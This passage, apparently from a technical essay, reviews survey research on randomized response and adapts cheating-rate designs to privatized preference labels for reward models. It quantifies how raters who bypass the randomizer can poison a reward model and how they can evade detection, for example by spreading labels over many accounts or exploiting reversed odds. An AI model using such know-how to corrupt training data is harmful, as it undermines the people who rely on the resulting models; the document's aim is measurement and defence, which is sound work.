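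Pure guessing is an unlikely explanation for these results, even though it would have produced nearly the same estimates. If everybody had said "yes" or "no" at random, the dice estimate would have been 44%, and if everybody had named a color at random, the card estimate would have been 50%, both within a point or so of the actual results. But people with better Dutch gave more honest answers in the card group, and guesses wouldn't depend on language skills. Van der Heijden and colleagues also tried the cards in a survey of the general population. Estimated car ownership was 68% with the cards and 67% with the direct question, and the estimate for extreme-right voters was zero with both methods. Widespread guessing would have moved the card estimates toward 50%. The card estimate for people with a personal loan was 30%, which matched the national credit register, while the direct estimate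 was only 16%.

The fraud study had other weaknesses. Only 30% of the people approached ended up in the analysis. Some may not have thought they were hiding income, since the offices counted reporting a new job late as fraud. Interviewers also moved people who couldn't cope with a method to the direct question, including 22% of the computer group, which makes the methods harder to compare.

Wolter and Preisendörfer ran a similar test in Germany with people with criminal convictions and found randomized response no better than asking directly. *Asking Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys* (Diekmann, Höglinger and Jann, 2012) reports that 42.5% of those asked directly denied their conviction.

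To measure how often a method makes innocent people look guilty, a study needs innocent people in its sample. *More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018) therefore included both cheats and honest people. It recruited 6,505 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and paid them $1 each with a possible $2 bonus. Each worker played one of two games with a digital die. In the prediction game, workers privately predicted a roll and then reported whether they had been right. Individual cheats couldn't be identified, but only a sixth of honest players should win, so the surplus of claimed wins gives the overall cheating rate. In the other game, workers had to roll a six, and the software recorded the roll. Later in the survey, Höglinger and Jann asked all the workers whether they had reported honestly, using either a direct question or one of three randomized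 methods.

| | Prediction game | Rolling a six |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who cheated | about 25% | about 5% |
| Cheats who admitted it, direct question | 10% | 71% |
| Cheats who admitted it, randomized methods | 9% to 28% | as few as 41% |
| Honest workers misclassified as cheats, crosswise model | 10.7% | 11.9% |

Forced response and the unrelated-question method made no significant difference in the prediction game. Forced response also gave a negative estimate of the cheating rate among honest workers, which suggests that some of them refused to admit to cheating when the randomizer told them to. Only the crosswise model, which has no obvious safe answer, got noticeably more cheats to confess. It was also the only method that wrongly implicated a large number of honest workers.

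### Random answers that look like confessions

Someone who picks a crosswise answer at random chooses each option half the time. After the researcher corrects for the randomizer, a group of such people appears half guilty, just as a careless rater's corrected labels appear to favor each response equally. If 22% to 24% of the honest workers had answered at random, the false-positive rate would therefore be 11% to 12%. Höglinger and Jann suspect confusion more than carelessness, because honest workers made no such mistakes when asked directly.

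These errors can make a method look better than it is. In the prediction game, the crosswise model estimated the cheating rate at about 15%, closer to the true 25% than any other method's estimate. But roughly 8 of those 15 percentage points came from honest workers, and the model classified fewer people correctly than any other method.

In *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, Höglinger and Diekmann (2017) found a way to detect the problem without checking answers against anyone's records. They asked 1,685 members of a German online panel about two things almost nobody there has experienced, receiving a donated organ and having Chagas disease, an infection found mainly in Latin America. When asked directly, none of 548 people reported a transplant and two of 547 reported the disease. The crosswise estimates were 8% and 5%. In the same survey, the crosswise estimate for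 excessive drinking was 12 percentage points higher than the direct one, and a good part of that difference could also be spurious.

They also asked whether people had completed the *Abitur*, the German university entrance qualification, which they could check against earlier answers from the same people. The false-positive rate was 7%, close to the rates for the two medical questions. False denials canceled the false positives almost exactly, so the overall estimate was about right even though many individual classifications were wrong.

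Random answers pull every estimate toward 50%, so they inflate estimates of rare behaviors and would deflate estimates of very common ones. Walzenbach and Hinz point out in *Pouring water into wine* that most tests of the crosswise model concerned disreputable behavior and treated a higher estimate as a better one. Disreputable behavior is usually rare, at least in surveys, so random answers from confused respondents would raise the estimate and be counted as an improvement.

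An earlier online survey of 6,494 Swiss students shows both kinds of error. Diekmann and colleagues asked some students about cheating and plagiarism directly, and asked others using three versions of randomized response or two versions of the crosswise model.

| Behavior | Direct question | Randomized response | Crosswise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying in an exam | 17.5% | 19.6% | 27.2% |
| Using crib notes | 8.8% | 12.7% | 15.0% |
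| Taking drugs for an exam | 3.4% | 0.6% | 9.9% |
| Partial plagiarism | 2.5% | 4.2% | 8.2% |
| Handing in someone else's work | 1.5% | −0.6% | 3.0% |

The negative figure in the last row suggests that students refused forced admissions, and the drug figure probably has the same cause. At the time, the researchers took the higher crosswise figures as a sign of honesty. All three later worked on the studies that exposed the false positives. Still, the crosswise model probably did lead some students to admit more, because random answers don't explain the whole table. If a fixed share of students had guessed, the gap between the crosswise model and the direct question would have been largest for the rarest behavior. Instead, it is largest for copying, the most common behavior, at nearly 10 points, and is only 1.5 points for handing in someone else's work.

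### Why the meta-analyses are more favorable

In 2005, Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues reviewed 35 years of research and concluded that randomized response gives more valid answers than direct questioning on average, though results varied widely. Sagoe and colleagues judged the crosswise model favorably in 2021. Both conclusions are compatible with the failures above.

Randomized response can be the best available method and still perform poorly. The Dutch fraud study supports it over other methods, but also shows that it missed half of the guilty. In the abstract of *Do randomized–response designs eliminate response biases?*, Böckenholt, Barlas and van der Heijden (2009) call randomized response the most effective survey method for sensitive topics, but report from their own data that it doesn't eliminate response biases.

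The 2005 review also covered mostly face-to-face and paper surveys, as Höglinger and Jann note, while many of the failures come from internet surveys. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau compared graduates' answers with university records and found that 33% of those with an unsatisfactory grade denied it to a telephone interviewer, but only 20% denied it online. A randomizer therefore has less dishonesty to remove online than when an interviewer asks the questions. The Dutch computer group doesn't fit this pattern, perhaps because so many of its members struggled with the computer.

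Van der Heijden, Frank and colleagues (2011), in *Some regression procedures for randomized response data*, note that the advantage of randomized response in the 2005 review was larger for more sensitive topics. If people would have answered a direct question honestly, the method can only add noise and mistakes.

The favorable evidence is weakest in how researchers measured validity. Höglinger and Jann say that the 2005 review found only six published studies on sensitive topics that could check individual answers. Researchers usually tested whether the method produced more admissions than a direct question. This is a reasonable test for forced response, because people who refuse a required "yes" lower its estimates, so a higher estimate probably comes from honest admissions. It is a poor test for the crosswise model, where confusion alone raises the estimate of a rare behavior. The 2021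 verdict is based largely on such comparisons, so it is much less secure than the older one.

Some of the good results for randomized response come from studies that checked answers against the truth. Pacific Standard's *Flipping Coins to Find the Truth* describes a survey of people who had voted on an anti-abortion "personhood" bill. Of those surveyed, 65% had voted against the bill, but only 40% said so when asked directly. The article recommends coin flips as a good way around this reluctance. The respondents were hiding a political opinion, which is closer to a preference label than benefit fraud is.

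### What makes people disobey

The best-documented motive is fear of looking guilty. Boeije and Lensvelt-Mulders (2002) interviewed respondents about a forced-response survey, and some admitted changing their answers because they didn't want to incriminate themselves falsely. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018) examined this fear in nine experiments in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*. Several of their randomized surveys produced lower estimates than direct questions did, and some of the estimates were negative. The researchers traced the problem to respondents' worry that others would take an innocent answer for an admission. The problem disappeared when the behavior was socially desirable or the researchers described it that way, and it shrank when they modified the procedure to reduce the worry.

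This motive affects innocent people at least as much as guilty ones, as in Clark and Desharnais's example of the soldier. Innocent people could comfortably answer "no" to a direct question, so their reason to disobey is the noise meant to protect them.

Distrust of the device is harder to separate from fear of the consequences. In the Dutch fraud study, interviewers rated 72% of people in the dice and card groups as showing no distrust, compared with 83% of those asked directly, so the privacy device seems to have made some people suspicious. Unemployed respondents were less willing to admit fraud than people who no longer received benefits, although the authorities had already dealt with everyone's case. Van der Heijden and colleagues infer that randomized response removes much of the embarrassment of admitting something but less of the fear of punishment.

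Many people don't understand the procedure or see the point of it. According to the interviewers, 17% of respondents found the dice procedure difficult and 21% found the card procedure difficult. About 18% would rather have answered the question straight away, and 9% called the method nonsensical. Van der Heijden and colleagues also mention a strong relation between understanding the cards and answering truthfully, but this doesn't show that a better explanation would make people honest, since those who understand may differ in other ways. In the telephone survey by Holbrook and Krosnick, 15.8% of people didn't answer the randomized question, compared with 0.6% for the direct question.

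The evidence on haste is weaker. Höglinger and Diekmann listed rushing past the instructions as one possible cause of false positives, along with some poorly chosen harmless questions and the lack of a "don't know" option. Each could explain only part of the errors, and they could not identify a single cause from the data.

Fear makes people avoid the incriminating answer, which lowers estimates, while confusion and haste pull estimates toward 50%. A survey with both frightened and confused respondents could produce a believable number by accident. The cheating-rate designs that count only people who always say "no" would miss many of the confused respondents.

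Respondents can also disobey the randomizer safely. In the Dutch online questionnaires that van der Heijden, Frank and colleagues describe, the dice rolls weren't recorded and respondents were told this, so they could give any answer they liked.

### Whether privacy makes people more honest

A promise of privacy can only help people who want to tell the truth but fear the consequences. Some of the Dutch benefit recipients were probably among them. The cheats in the prediction game had less to fear from telling the truth, because the researchers had told everyone that their answers wouldn't affect payment. Yet 90% of them denied cheating when asked directly, and forced response made no difference. They may have felt ashamed or not believed the assurance.

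Privacy may even reduce honesty. The workers who had to roll a six could guess that the software knew the result, and 71% of the cheats who were asked directly confessed. Fewer confessed under each of the randomized methods. Höglinger and Jann suggest, as Wolter and Preisendörfer had, that the randomizer gave cover to people who would otherwise have felt compelled to tell the truth. A dishonest rater would have the same cover. The evidence is weak, because only about 20 of the workers who were asked directly had cheated in this game, and none of the differences was statistically significant at the 5% level.

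For these paid workers, the chance of being checked had a larger effect than any of the methods for protecting their answers. Cheating fell from 25% in the game where the roll was private to 5% in the game where the software could see it, and the share of cheaters who admitted cheating when asked directly rose from 10% to 71%. The fall in cheating is a fair comparison because the researchers assigned the games at random. The rise in admissions does not necessarily mean that observation made the same people more honest, since the few who cheat under observation may be unusually open about it.

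A randomizer can also change how people are dishonest. When asked a direct question, a dishonest person can only lie. With a die, people can also ignore the roll, and some do even though they have nothing to hide. For preference labels, a report that ignores the randomizer distorts the result more than a lie does, so privacy would increase the damage if it turned liars into noncompliant raters, even if the number of dishonest people stayed the same.

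## Which cheating-rate designs work for preference data

Survey researchers built their cheating-rate designs for respondents who answer a few embarrassing questions once. Preference raters differ from those respondents on nearly every point the designs depend on.

| | Survey respondent | Preference rater |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answer | Nearly always "no" | None that holds for every comparison |
| Answers per person | One or a few | Often hundreds |
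| True answer | A fact, such as having used steroids | Often a matter of taste, sometimes unsettled |
| Pay | None, or a fee that doesn't depend on the answers | Wages, which may depend on passing checks |
| Identity | Usually not kept | An account that links all of a person's labels |

Preference comparisons have no safe answer like the "no" in a survey, but this is the easiest problem to fix. The collector can choose one answer to each comparison in advance and treat it as the "no". It could be the wrong label on a question with a known answer, the response that favors a certain company, or the response listed first.

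Pay is a harder problem because it changes how people cheat. Frightened respondents avoid one particular answer, and most of the survey designs detect cheating from that one-sidedness. A rater who wants to finish quickly clicks without reading, and those clicks favor neither response. People do this even when they have little to gain. In *Addressing Measurement Errors in Ranking Questions for the Social Sciences*, Atsusaka and Kim (2025) asked 1,082 American adults to rank party, race, gender and religion by importance to their identity, and estimated that about 30% answered at random.

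Having many labels from each account helps the collector, but it defeats one purpose of Clark and Desharnais's original method, which was to measure cheating without revealing who had cheated. With enough labels from one person, a collector can often tell whether that person cheated.

The adaptations that follow are original calculations. No published study appears to have tried any of them on preference data.

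### Two groups with different ε

Suppose a collector randomly assigns raters to two groups with privacy parameters ε₁ and ε₂, and gives both groups the same known-answer questions. Let γ be the share of reports that bypass the randomizer, and b the chance that such a report gives the right label. The other reports come from raters who enter the right label with probability a and let the randomizer work. The expected agreement with the right answers in group i is then

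rᵢ = (1 − γ)·[1/2 + (a − 1/2)/c(εᵢ)] + γ·b.

Collecting the terms gives

rᵢ = 1/2 + X/c(εᵢ) + Y,

with X = (1 − γ)(a − 1/2) and Y = γ(b − 1/2).

X comes from raters who obey the randomizer, so more noise shrinks its effect. Y comes from those who bypass it, so its effect is the same at any ε. Two groups give two equations, and their solution is

X = (r₂ − r₁) / (1/c(ε₂) − 1/c(ε₁))

Y = r₁ − 1/2 − X/c(ε₁).

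At ε = 0 the randomizer would be a fair coin, and raters who followed it would agree with the right answers half the time. Any departure from 50% would have to come from raters who bypassed it. The collector can draw a straight line through the agreement rates of the two real groups and extend it to ε = 0, much as Clark and Desharnais extend theirs to a group where everyone must say "yes".

Take ε = 1 and ε = 3, for which 1/c(ε) is 0.4621 and 0.9051, and an honest accuracy of 80%. If 10% of raters bypass the randomizer and always report the wrong label, agreement is 57.5% in one group and 69.4% in the other. The solution is

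X = (0.6944 − 0.5748) / (0.9051 − 0.4621) = 0.27

Y = 0.5748 − 0.5 − 0.27 × 0.4621 = −0.05.

Y depends on what the noncompliant raters report as well as how many there are, so it is not itself a cheating rate. Since b lies between 0 and 1, γ must be at least twice the absolute value of Y. Here that minimum is 10%, which equals the true rate because the noncompliant raters are always wrong. If they skipped the randomizer to report their sincere opinions, Y would be 0.03 and the minimum would be only 6%. A collector willing to assume that everyone who skips is sincere, and as accurate as the other raters, can estimate γ itself as Y/(X + Y), which in this second case gives 0.03/0.30 = 10%.

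The two kinds of bypassing can also cancel out. If 6% of raters always report the wrong label and another 10% skip the randomizer and report sincerely, Y is zero even though 16% are noncompliant.

To have a 90% chance, at the 5% significance level, of detecting the 10% of raters who always report the wrong label, the collector needs about 10,500 answers, half from each group and each from a different rater. Detecting sincere skipping that affects a tenth of the labels takes about 26,500 answers. But if every rater skips occasionally, those answers can come from 1,000 raters answering 26 or 27 questions each. That workload is realistic, and it is enough to detect a habit that is very hard to detect in any single rater.

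The method also works when there is no right answer. A fair coin would split the reports evenly in any direction the collector chose beforehand, including for or against a company's products. In the retirement example, where 70% of raters prefer the cautious answer, suppose a tenth of all raters bypass the randomizer to promote the risky one. The cautious answer then gets 53.3% of the reports at ε = 1 and 61.3% at ε = 3. Y is again −0.05, and the collector can calculate it without knowing the 70% figure.

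### Random clicks and ordinary lies

The results are much worse for other kinds of dishonesty. In this table, 10% of raters misbehave in the way described, and honest accuracy is 80% throughout.

| Behavior of the 10% | Agreement at ε = 1 | Agreement at ε = 3 | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, like everyone else | 63.9% | 77.2% | 0.30 | 0 |
| Bypass, always report the wrong label | 57.5% | 69.4% | 0.27 | −0.05 |
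| Bypass, report their own preference | 65.5% | 77.4% | 0.27 | +0.03 |
| Bypass, click at random | 62.5% | 74.4% | 0.27 | 0 |
| Obey, click at random | 62.5% | 74.4% | 0.27 | 0 |
| Obey, enter the opposite of their preference | 61.1% | 71.7% | 0.24 | 0 |

Raters who click at random are right half the time with or without the randomizer, so they add nothing to Y. They lower X to 0.27, but a pool of entirely honest raters with an accuracy of 77% would produce the same X and the same agreement at every ε. Collecting more data or adding groups would therefore not help tell the two pools apart. Liars who obey the randomizer are just as hard to detect, because their pool matches an honest one with an accuracy of 74%.

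The extended crosswise model doesn't detect guessing for the same reason. Sayed and colleagues show that random answers don't change its estimate of how many people always choose "different", just as they don't change Y.

This limits the design's use in training reward models. Methods such as *SquareχPO* are meant to tolerate corrupted labels, and their theory treats the corrupted share as a given number between 0 and 1/2. The two-group design could provide a lower bound on the part of that share introduced after the randomizer. It does not measure corruption before the randomizer, where most careless clicking and all ordinary lying would occur.

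Shuffling the order of the responses can help detect some careless raters. Atsusaka and Kim prove that if the order of the items is random, any answering pattern that ignores their content, such as a zigzag down the page, produces every ranking equally often. With two responses, a rater who always clicks on the first one therefore matches the right answer half the time, on average. Counting clicks by position can expose such a rater individually and also works for a whole group, but it misses careless raters who vary their clicks. If 10% of raters always click on the first response and obey the randomizer, the first response gets 52.3% of the reports at ε = 1 and 54.5% at ε = 3. If they bypass the randomizer, it gets 55% at both values of ε.

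To find the rest, the collector needs to know how accurate an honest rater would be. Suppose trusted raters, working without a randomizer, get 80% of the known-answer questions right. A pool of honest raters should then have an X of 0.30. If the collector finds an X of 0.27 and a Y of zero, X is 10% lower than expected, which could mean that 10% of raters click at random or that 5% lie. The estimate is sensitive to the benchmark. If honest accuracy were 81%, the share of random clickers would be 13%.

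Survey researchers have had trouble with such benchmarks even when the answer was a plain fact. Sayed and colleagues used a control statement about holding an athlete's license, which should have been true of every athlete in their surveys. Some athletes apparently didn't know they had one, because their sports association had arranged it. *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (Atsusaka and Stevenson, 2020) proposes a sensitive control question whose true rate researchers already know. The equivalent for raters would be a comparison on a sensitive topic with a known answer, so that they treat it like the comparisons of interest, but agreed answers are hardest to find on sensitive topics.

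### Equal cheating and equal privacy

The two-group calculation assumes that raters in both groups bypass the randomizer equally often and in the same way, but the groups don't get equal protection. At ε = 3, the randomizer flips fewer than one label in 20, so a single label can raise an observer's confidence about a rater's preference from 50% to 95%, compared with 73% at ε = 1. Raters in the ε = 3 group give up most of their privacy so that the collector can check on everyone.

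If raters cheat more at a higher ε, the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose 5% of raters at ε = 1 and 15% at ε = 3 bypass the randomizer to report the wrong label. Agreement is then 60.7% and 65.6%, respectively. These rates give a Y of +0.055, but the true average is −0.05. A collector who assumed that noncompliant raters were sincere would conclude that a third of the reports skipped the randomizer and that none of them were malicious.

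A third group provides a check, because three points may not lie on a straight line. If a group at ε = 2 had a cheating rate of 10%, its agreement would be about 1.6 percentage points above the line through the other two groups. Detecting a deviation that small takes around 15,000 answers per group.

Some reactions to the noise don't cause this problem. Raters at ε = 1 have to report a false preference almost six times as often as raters at ε = 3, so they have many more chances to refuse. But if both groups refuse one flip in ten, their agreement is the same as if they skipped the randomizer for one label in ten, and the formulas still hold.

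*Differential Aggregation against General Colluding Attackers* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023) develops a similar design for numerical data. In an early version, each user sends two noisy reports, one with a small ε for studying the attackers and one with a larger ε for estimating the average. Attackers could defeat this by behaving well on the noisier report. Du and colleagues therefore randomly assign each user a single ε, and users with a smaller ε report several times so that everyone has the same total ε. For preference labels, raters at ε = 1 would report each label three times with fresh flips, which would lower everyone's protection to ε = 3.

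Their method can also learn more from one group than a preference collector can. With a small ε, honest numerical reports spread almost evenly over the possible range, so false values that cluster stand out. A preference label has only two possible values, so a group yields only a single proportion. Du and colleagues focus on attackers who send whatever value they like. They note that false data passed through the randomizer does less damage but is harder to detect.

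Both groups can have strong privacy if the randomizer keeps 73% of labels and flips 27% in one group, as usual for ε = 1, and does the reverse in the other. Both groups then have an ε of 1, because a label that is usually flipped reveals as much as one that is usually kept. *Modeling Evasive Response Bias in Randomized Response* describes reversed odds as a common choice in the two-group survey design, and Heck, Hoffmann and Moshagen (2017) use them for the extended crosswise model in *Detecting nonadherence without loss in efficiency*.

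With reversed odds, X has opposite effects in the two groups and drops out when the collector adds their agreement rates:

Y = (r₁ + r₂ − 1) / 2.

When 10% of raters bypass the randomizer and always report the wrong label, agreement is 57.5% in the usual group and 32.5% in the reversed one. The sum is 90%, so Y is −0.05. Detecting this takes about 1,000 answers with these groups, compared with 10,500 with groups at ε = 1 and ε = 3.

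In an example from Heck and colleagues, half the respondents ignore the instructions and choose "one yes, one no" 90% of the time. With only one group, a true rate of 10% can then appear to be 70%, and the error can go unnoticed. A second group with reversed odds would make the problem obvious because its estimate would be −10%, which is impossible.

However, a rater who understands the reversed odds can evade the check. The collector counts a report for A in the reversed group as evidence for B, so a rater who wants to promote B would report B in the usual group and A in the reversed one. If 10% of raters did this on the known-answer questions to promote wrong answers, the two agreement rates would still add up to 100%, and the data would match an honest pool with an accuracy of 66%. With ε = 1 and ε = 3, the same rater would report B in both groups and would contribute to Y. Reversed odds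 are therefore better for measuring habit and misunderstanding, while different values of ε are better for measuring deliberate manipulation. Reversed instructions might also cause misunderstanding, since they tell raters to report the response they like less nearly three times in four.

### Several labels from each rater

The survey designs that ask each person several questions need no second group. In the two-question formula, a right label on a known-answer question can count as "yes". If 10% of raters always report the wrong label at ε = 1, 57.5% of raters give the right label on each question and 36.7% give it on both. The formula then estimates the honest share as 0.575² / 0.367 = 0.90, which means a cheating rate of 10%.

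The formula assumes that the true answers to two questions are unrelated, which is nearly true of known-answer questions. Raters differ in skill, but the randomizer obscures the differences. If half the raters were 90% accurate and the other half 70%, the formula would give a cheating rate of 0.5% when nobody cheated. On questions of taste, the assumption can fail completely. If half the raters always preferred cautious financial advice and the other half never did, the formula would give a cheating rate of 18% at ε = 1 even if every rater were honest.

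Random clickers also go undetected here. If they made up 10% of the pool, the estimated cheating rate would be 0.4%, slightly less than ordinary differences in skill would produce.

With more labels per rater, the collector need not assume anything about how the true answers are related. At ε = 1, each report from an obedient rater has at most a 73% chance of pointing in a direction chosen beforehand. The chance that all of them do is therefore at most 39% for three labels, 4.4% for ten and 0.2% for 20. If 10% of raters favor one company in all 20 reports, at least 9.8% of raters bypassed the randomizer, whatever their true preferences. A survey with three questions could not use this argument, because obedient raters could give three matching reports up to 39% of the time.

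But by then the collector can also identify most of the cheats. To avoid that, the collector has to ask each rater for only a few labels, and then needs either a second group or the assumption about unrelated answers. The argument also covers only raters who bypass the randomizer every time, since someone who bypasses it for one label in ten won't have a perfect record.

Preference data has a rough equivalent of the "ever" and "last year" steroid questions. The collector can show the same comparison twice with the responses in a different order, since a rater with a settled view should enter the same preference both times. At ε = 1, the two reports from such a rater match 60.7% of the time. If 10% of raters click at random, the match rate falls to 59.6%. It would fall by the same amount if every rater were honest but changed their mind on 5% of the repeated comparisons. Honest raters can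 contradict themselves in this way, whereas honest answers to the steroid questions cannot logically conflict.

### A group without a randomizer

Van den Hout and colleagues estimated cheating by asking one group directly, without randomization. For preference raters, this is the two-group design with an infinite ε in one group, so 1/c(ε) is 1 for that group. If 10% of raters always report the wrong label, agreement is 72% in the direct group and 57.5% in the group at ε = 1, and Y is again −0.05.

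Raters in the direct group give up all protection from the collector, and the collector gains little in return. Detecting those 10% takes about 8,400 answers with a direct group, compared with 10,500 when the less protected group has an ε of 3. The collector could limit direct questions to harmless comparisons, such as which of two summaries matches a text. But people may follow the randomizer on harmless questions and ignore it on sensitive ones.

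The assumption of equal cheating is also least plausible here, since the estimated rates in the Dutch benefit survey were 16% with the randomizer and 54% without it. Van den Hout and colleagues note that their model, which estimates a separate cheating rate for each group, also works with two randomized groups. A collector could therefore have every rater use a randomizer, give the two groups different values of ε, and ask each rater two or three known-answer questions. Two questions yield six independent proportions from which to estimate five unknowns, three describing the true pattern of right and wrong entries and two giving the cheating rates. The collector would then not need to assume equal cheating, although van den Hout and colleagues warn that such estimates can be imprecise even with enough proportions.

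The larger model still assumes that cheats always report in the same direction. Random clickers produce each combination of right and wrong answers equally often, with or without a randomizer. If random clickers are equally common in both groups, the model counts them as honest raters who are guessing.

A direct group could also help test whether privacy makes raters more honest about sensitive preferences. Suppose 40% of raters prefer an embarrassing response, 30% say so directly, and the corrected estimate from the randomized group is 36%. Some people may have answered more honestly because of the randomizer. But the estimate would also be 36% if nobody had become more honest and 30% of the randomized group had clicked at random. Atsusaka and Kim found about that share of random answers in their ranking survey.

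## How much an undetected rater can move a reward model

Some dishonest raters will escape every test and estimate described so far. The damage they can do depends mostly on whether they enter false preferences into the randomizer or bypass it. Bypassing it does more damage because the correction that removes the noise also multiplies the weight of reports that had no noise added.

### What 5% of raters can do

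Suppose 1,000 raters compare two answers, opinion is evenly split, and 50 of the raters always back answer A. About half of the 50 would have preferred A anyway. If all 50 enter A and do not tamper with the randomizer, 52.5% of the entries favor A. The collector's estimate will also average 52.5%, which is 2.5 percentage points too high at any ε.

If the 50 bypass the randomizer and report A directly, the other 950 still send about 475 reports for each answer, since flipping an even split leaves it even. The collector receives 525 reports for A. It can't tell that 50 of them skipped the randomizer, so it multiplies the whole surplus above one half by the noise correction factor c(ε):

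0.5 + 2.16 × (0.525 − 0.5) = 0.554 at ε = 1

0.5 + 4.08 × (0.525 − 0.5) = 0.602 at ε = 0.5

The error is now 5.4 points at ε = 1 and 10.2 points at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.1, where c(ε) is about 20, the same 50 raters would make an evenly split group look unanimous.

A reward model trained on a false majority gives the less popular answer a higher score. The table shows the size of that lead under the Bradley-Terry model, and the share of raters who would have to back the less popular answer to reverse a real 60–40 majority.

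| | Lie, any ε | Bypass, ε = 2 | Bypass, ε = 1 | Bypass, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share for A (true share 50%) | 52.5% | 53.3% | 55.4% | 60.2% |
| False lead in score | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Dishonest raters needed to reverse 60–40 | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.5% | 4.7% |

Leaving out the correction would not help. The correction moves the estimate further from 50% but never to the other side, so 8.5% of raters can reverse the majority at ε = 1 with or without it. They can do this because flipping shrinks the honest majority's lead from 20 points to about 9 but does not dilute the cheats' reports.

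Hiring more raters doesn't reduce the error from cheating if the same proportion cheat. With 1,000 raters at ε = 1, the standard error is 3.4 points, so an error of 5.4 points could be mistaken for chance. With 100,000 raters, the standard error falls to 0.34 points, but the error from cheating is still 5.4. When opinion is evenly split and the cheats all back the same answer, the number needed to shift the estimate by one standard error is the square root of the number of raters. This is 32 cheats among 1,000 raters, or 316 among 100,000. These numbers are the same at every ε because the correction multiplies the cheats' effect and the chance error by the same factor.

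### Why a better randomizer would not help

A collector might look for a different randomizer that gives the same privacy without this weakness, or for a statistic that resists false reports, as a median resists extreme values. Cheu and colleagues proved that neither can solve the problem for yes-or-no data. Their result covers non-interactive protocols, in which each person sends one message and the collector doesn't adapt its questions to earlier messages. If an attacker controls m of the n participants, every such protocol with ε-local differential privacy has a worst-case error of at least the order of

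1/(ε√n) + m/(εn).

The first term is the ordinary cost of privacy, and the second is what the attack adds. False entries that go through the randomizer add only about m/n. (The 1/ε stands in for c(ε), which is close to 2/ε when ε is small.)

The proof relies on the fact that any ε-private randomizer for a yes-or-no answer is equivalent to randomized response followed by further processing of its output. An attacker who can defeat randomized response can therefore defeat any other such randomizer by choosing that output and then applying the same processing.

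The second step is an attack on randomized response itself, in which m randomly chosen participants all report "yes". In the example above, 525 reports for A could come from an evenly split group with 50 cheats, or from an entirely honest group in which 55.4% prefer A. The two groups produce such similar reports that no method can reliably give the right estimate for both. Discarding outliers doesn't help, because there are only two possible reports and a false A looks the same as an honest one.

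The exact theorem is weaker than the summary. It guarantees only that a protocol will make an error of the stated size with a probability of at least 1 in 78, either with the attack or without it. This shows how the error must grow with m and 1/ε, but not that a large error is likely in any given use. Cheu and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the error of randomized response that grows in the same way, so no other method can do much better. For 50 cheats among 1,000 raters at ε = 1, the total error, including chance, is below about 20 points with 95% probability.

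Attackers can distort the results more when people choose among many options. With d possible answers, an attacker can shift the estimated distribution by roughly m√d/(εn), and some popular randomizers allow an error of about md/(εn). A collector worried about cheating therefore has a reason to ask raters to compare two responses instead of choosing among dozens.

### How detection limits the damage

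These results assume each person sends one message, but most raters submit many labels. A rater who always bypasses the randomizer to favor the same company soon stands out. To stay hidden, the rater has to report against the company some of the time, and each such report cancels one in its favor.

Suppose the collector tests for this pattern at ε = 1 and is willing to flag at most 1% of honest raters who prefer the company's product every time. The next table shows how much weight a careful cheat can get, where weight is the average corrected label. An honest rater with the same preference has a weight of 1.

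| Comparisons involving the company | Most reports in its favor without being flagged | Weight of each label |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.16 |
| 20 | 19 | 1.95 |
| 100 | 83 | 1.43 |
| 1,000 | 763 | 1.14 |

Across 1,000 labels, bypassing the randomizer is only 14% more effective than lying through it. Only raters who submit a few labels on the subject get the full multiplier, so an attacker would do better with 100 accounts submitting ten labels each than with one account submitting 1,000. The table also assumes that the collector thought to test for this company. A rater who pushes in a direction that nobody checks can keep the full multiplier indefinitely.

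### False labels before and after the noise

Theorists who study reward models usually count corrupted labels rather than dishonest raters. Let α be the share of corrupted labels. A label can be corrupted before randomization, for example by a lie or a careless click, or afterward, when someone replaces the randomizer's output.

Zhou and colleagues derived error bounds for both cases, using a corrected training loss. Ordinary logistic regression codes a label for A as 1 and a label for B as 0. Their version replaces the reported label z with

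(z + p − 1) · c(ε),

where p is the probability that the randomizer keeps a label. At ε = 1, a report for A becomes 1.58 and a report for B becomes −0.58, so that entries of A and B still average 1 and 0 after the flips.

The two codes are 2.16 apart, which is c(ε). Someone who changes a report from B to A therefore shifts the training signal by 2.16, while someone who changes an entry shifts it by 1 on average. This difference carries through the proof to the final bounds. Without constants, the error in the reward model's weights is at most of the order of

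α + c(ε)/√n for corruption before privacy, and

c(ε)·α + c(ε)/√n for corruption after privacy.

The same expressions bound how much average reward a language model loses if trained on those scores. In both expressions, more data shrinks the second term but not the term containing α.

These versions require the comparisons to cover every combination of the reward model's features reasonably well. Without that assumption, the corruption terms become √α and c(ε)·√α, which are much larger. Zhou and colleagues also proved bounds with these larger terms for DPO. They believe the extra factor of c(ε) is unavoidable when coverage is good, but suspect that a better analysis could reduce it to √c(ε) otherwise.

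The square root makes sense because Zhou and colleagues let the adversary choose which labels to corrupt. An adversary with 1% of the labels could put them all on one topic, which might leave the reward model completely wrong on 1% of comparisons and right on the rest. The root-mean-square error would be √0.01, or 10%. If the adversary spread the same labels evenly, the error would be about 1% everywhere.

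### A test on financial advice

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the order matters for a real language model by training GPT2-large, a small model from 2019, on the 1,697 synthetic finance comparisons described earlier. They first trained it to imitate the low-risk responses, then used about 1,440 of the comparisons for preference training with a version of DPO that corrects for the flips. They set α to 10%. Llama 3 70B, a larger model, then judged whether the final answers were better than those from before preference training.

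| ε | Win rate, corruption before privacy | Win rate, corruption after privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.6% ± 5.1 | 65.4% ± 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 64.4% ± 2.8 | 58.6% ± 2.6 |

The spreads are standard deviations over five random seeds. At ε = 1, the 4.2-point gap is about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The 5.8-point gap at ε = 0.5 is much better evidence, at more than three times its standard error. With flips at ε = 0.5 and no corruption, the win rate was 65.8% ± 5.6, so false labels before the flips seem to have done little harm, while those after the flips lowered the win rate by about seven points.

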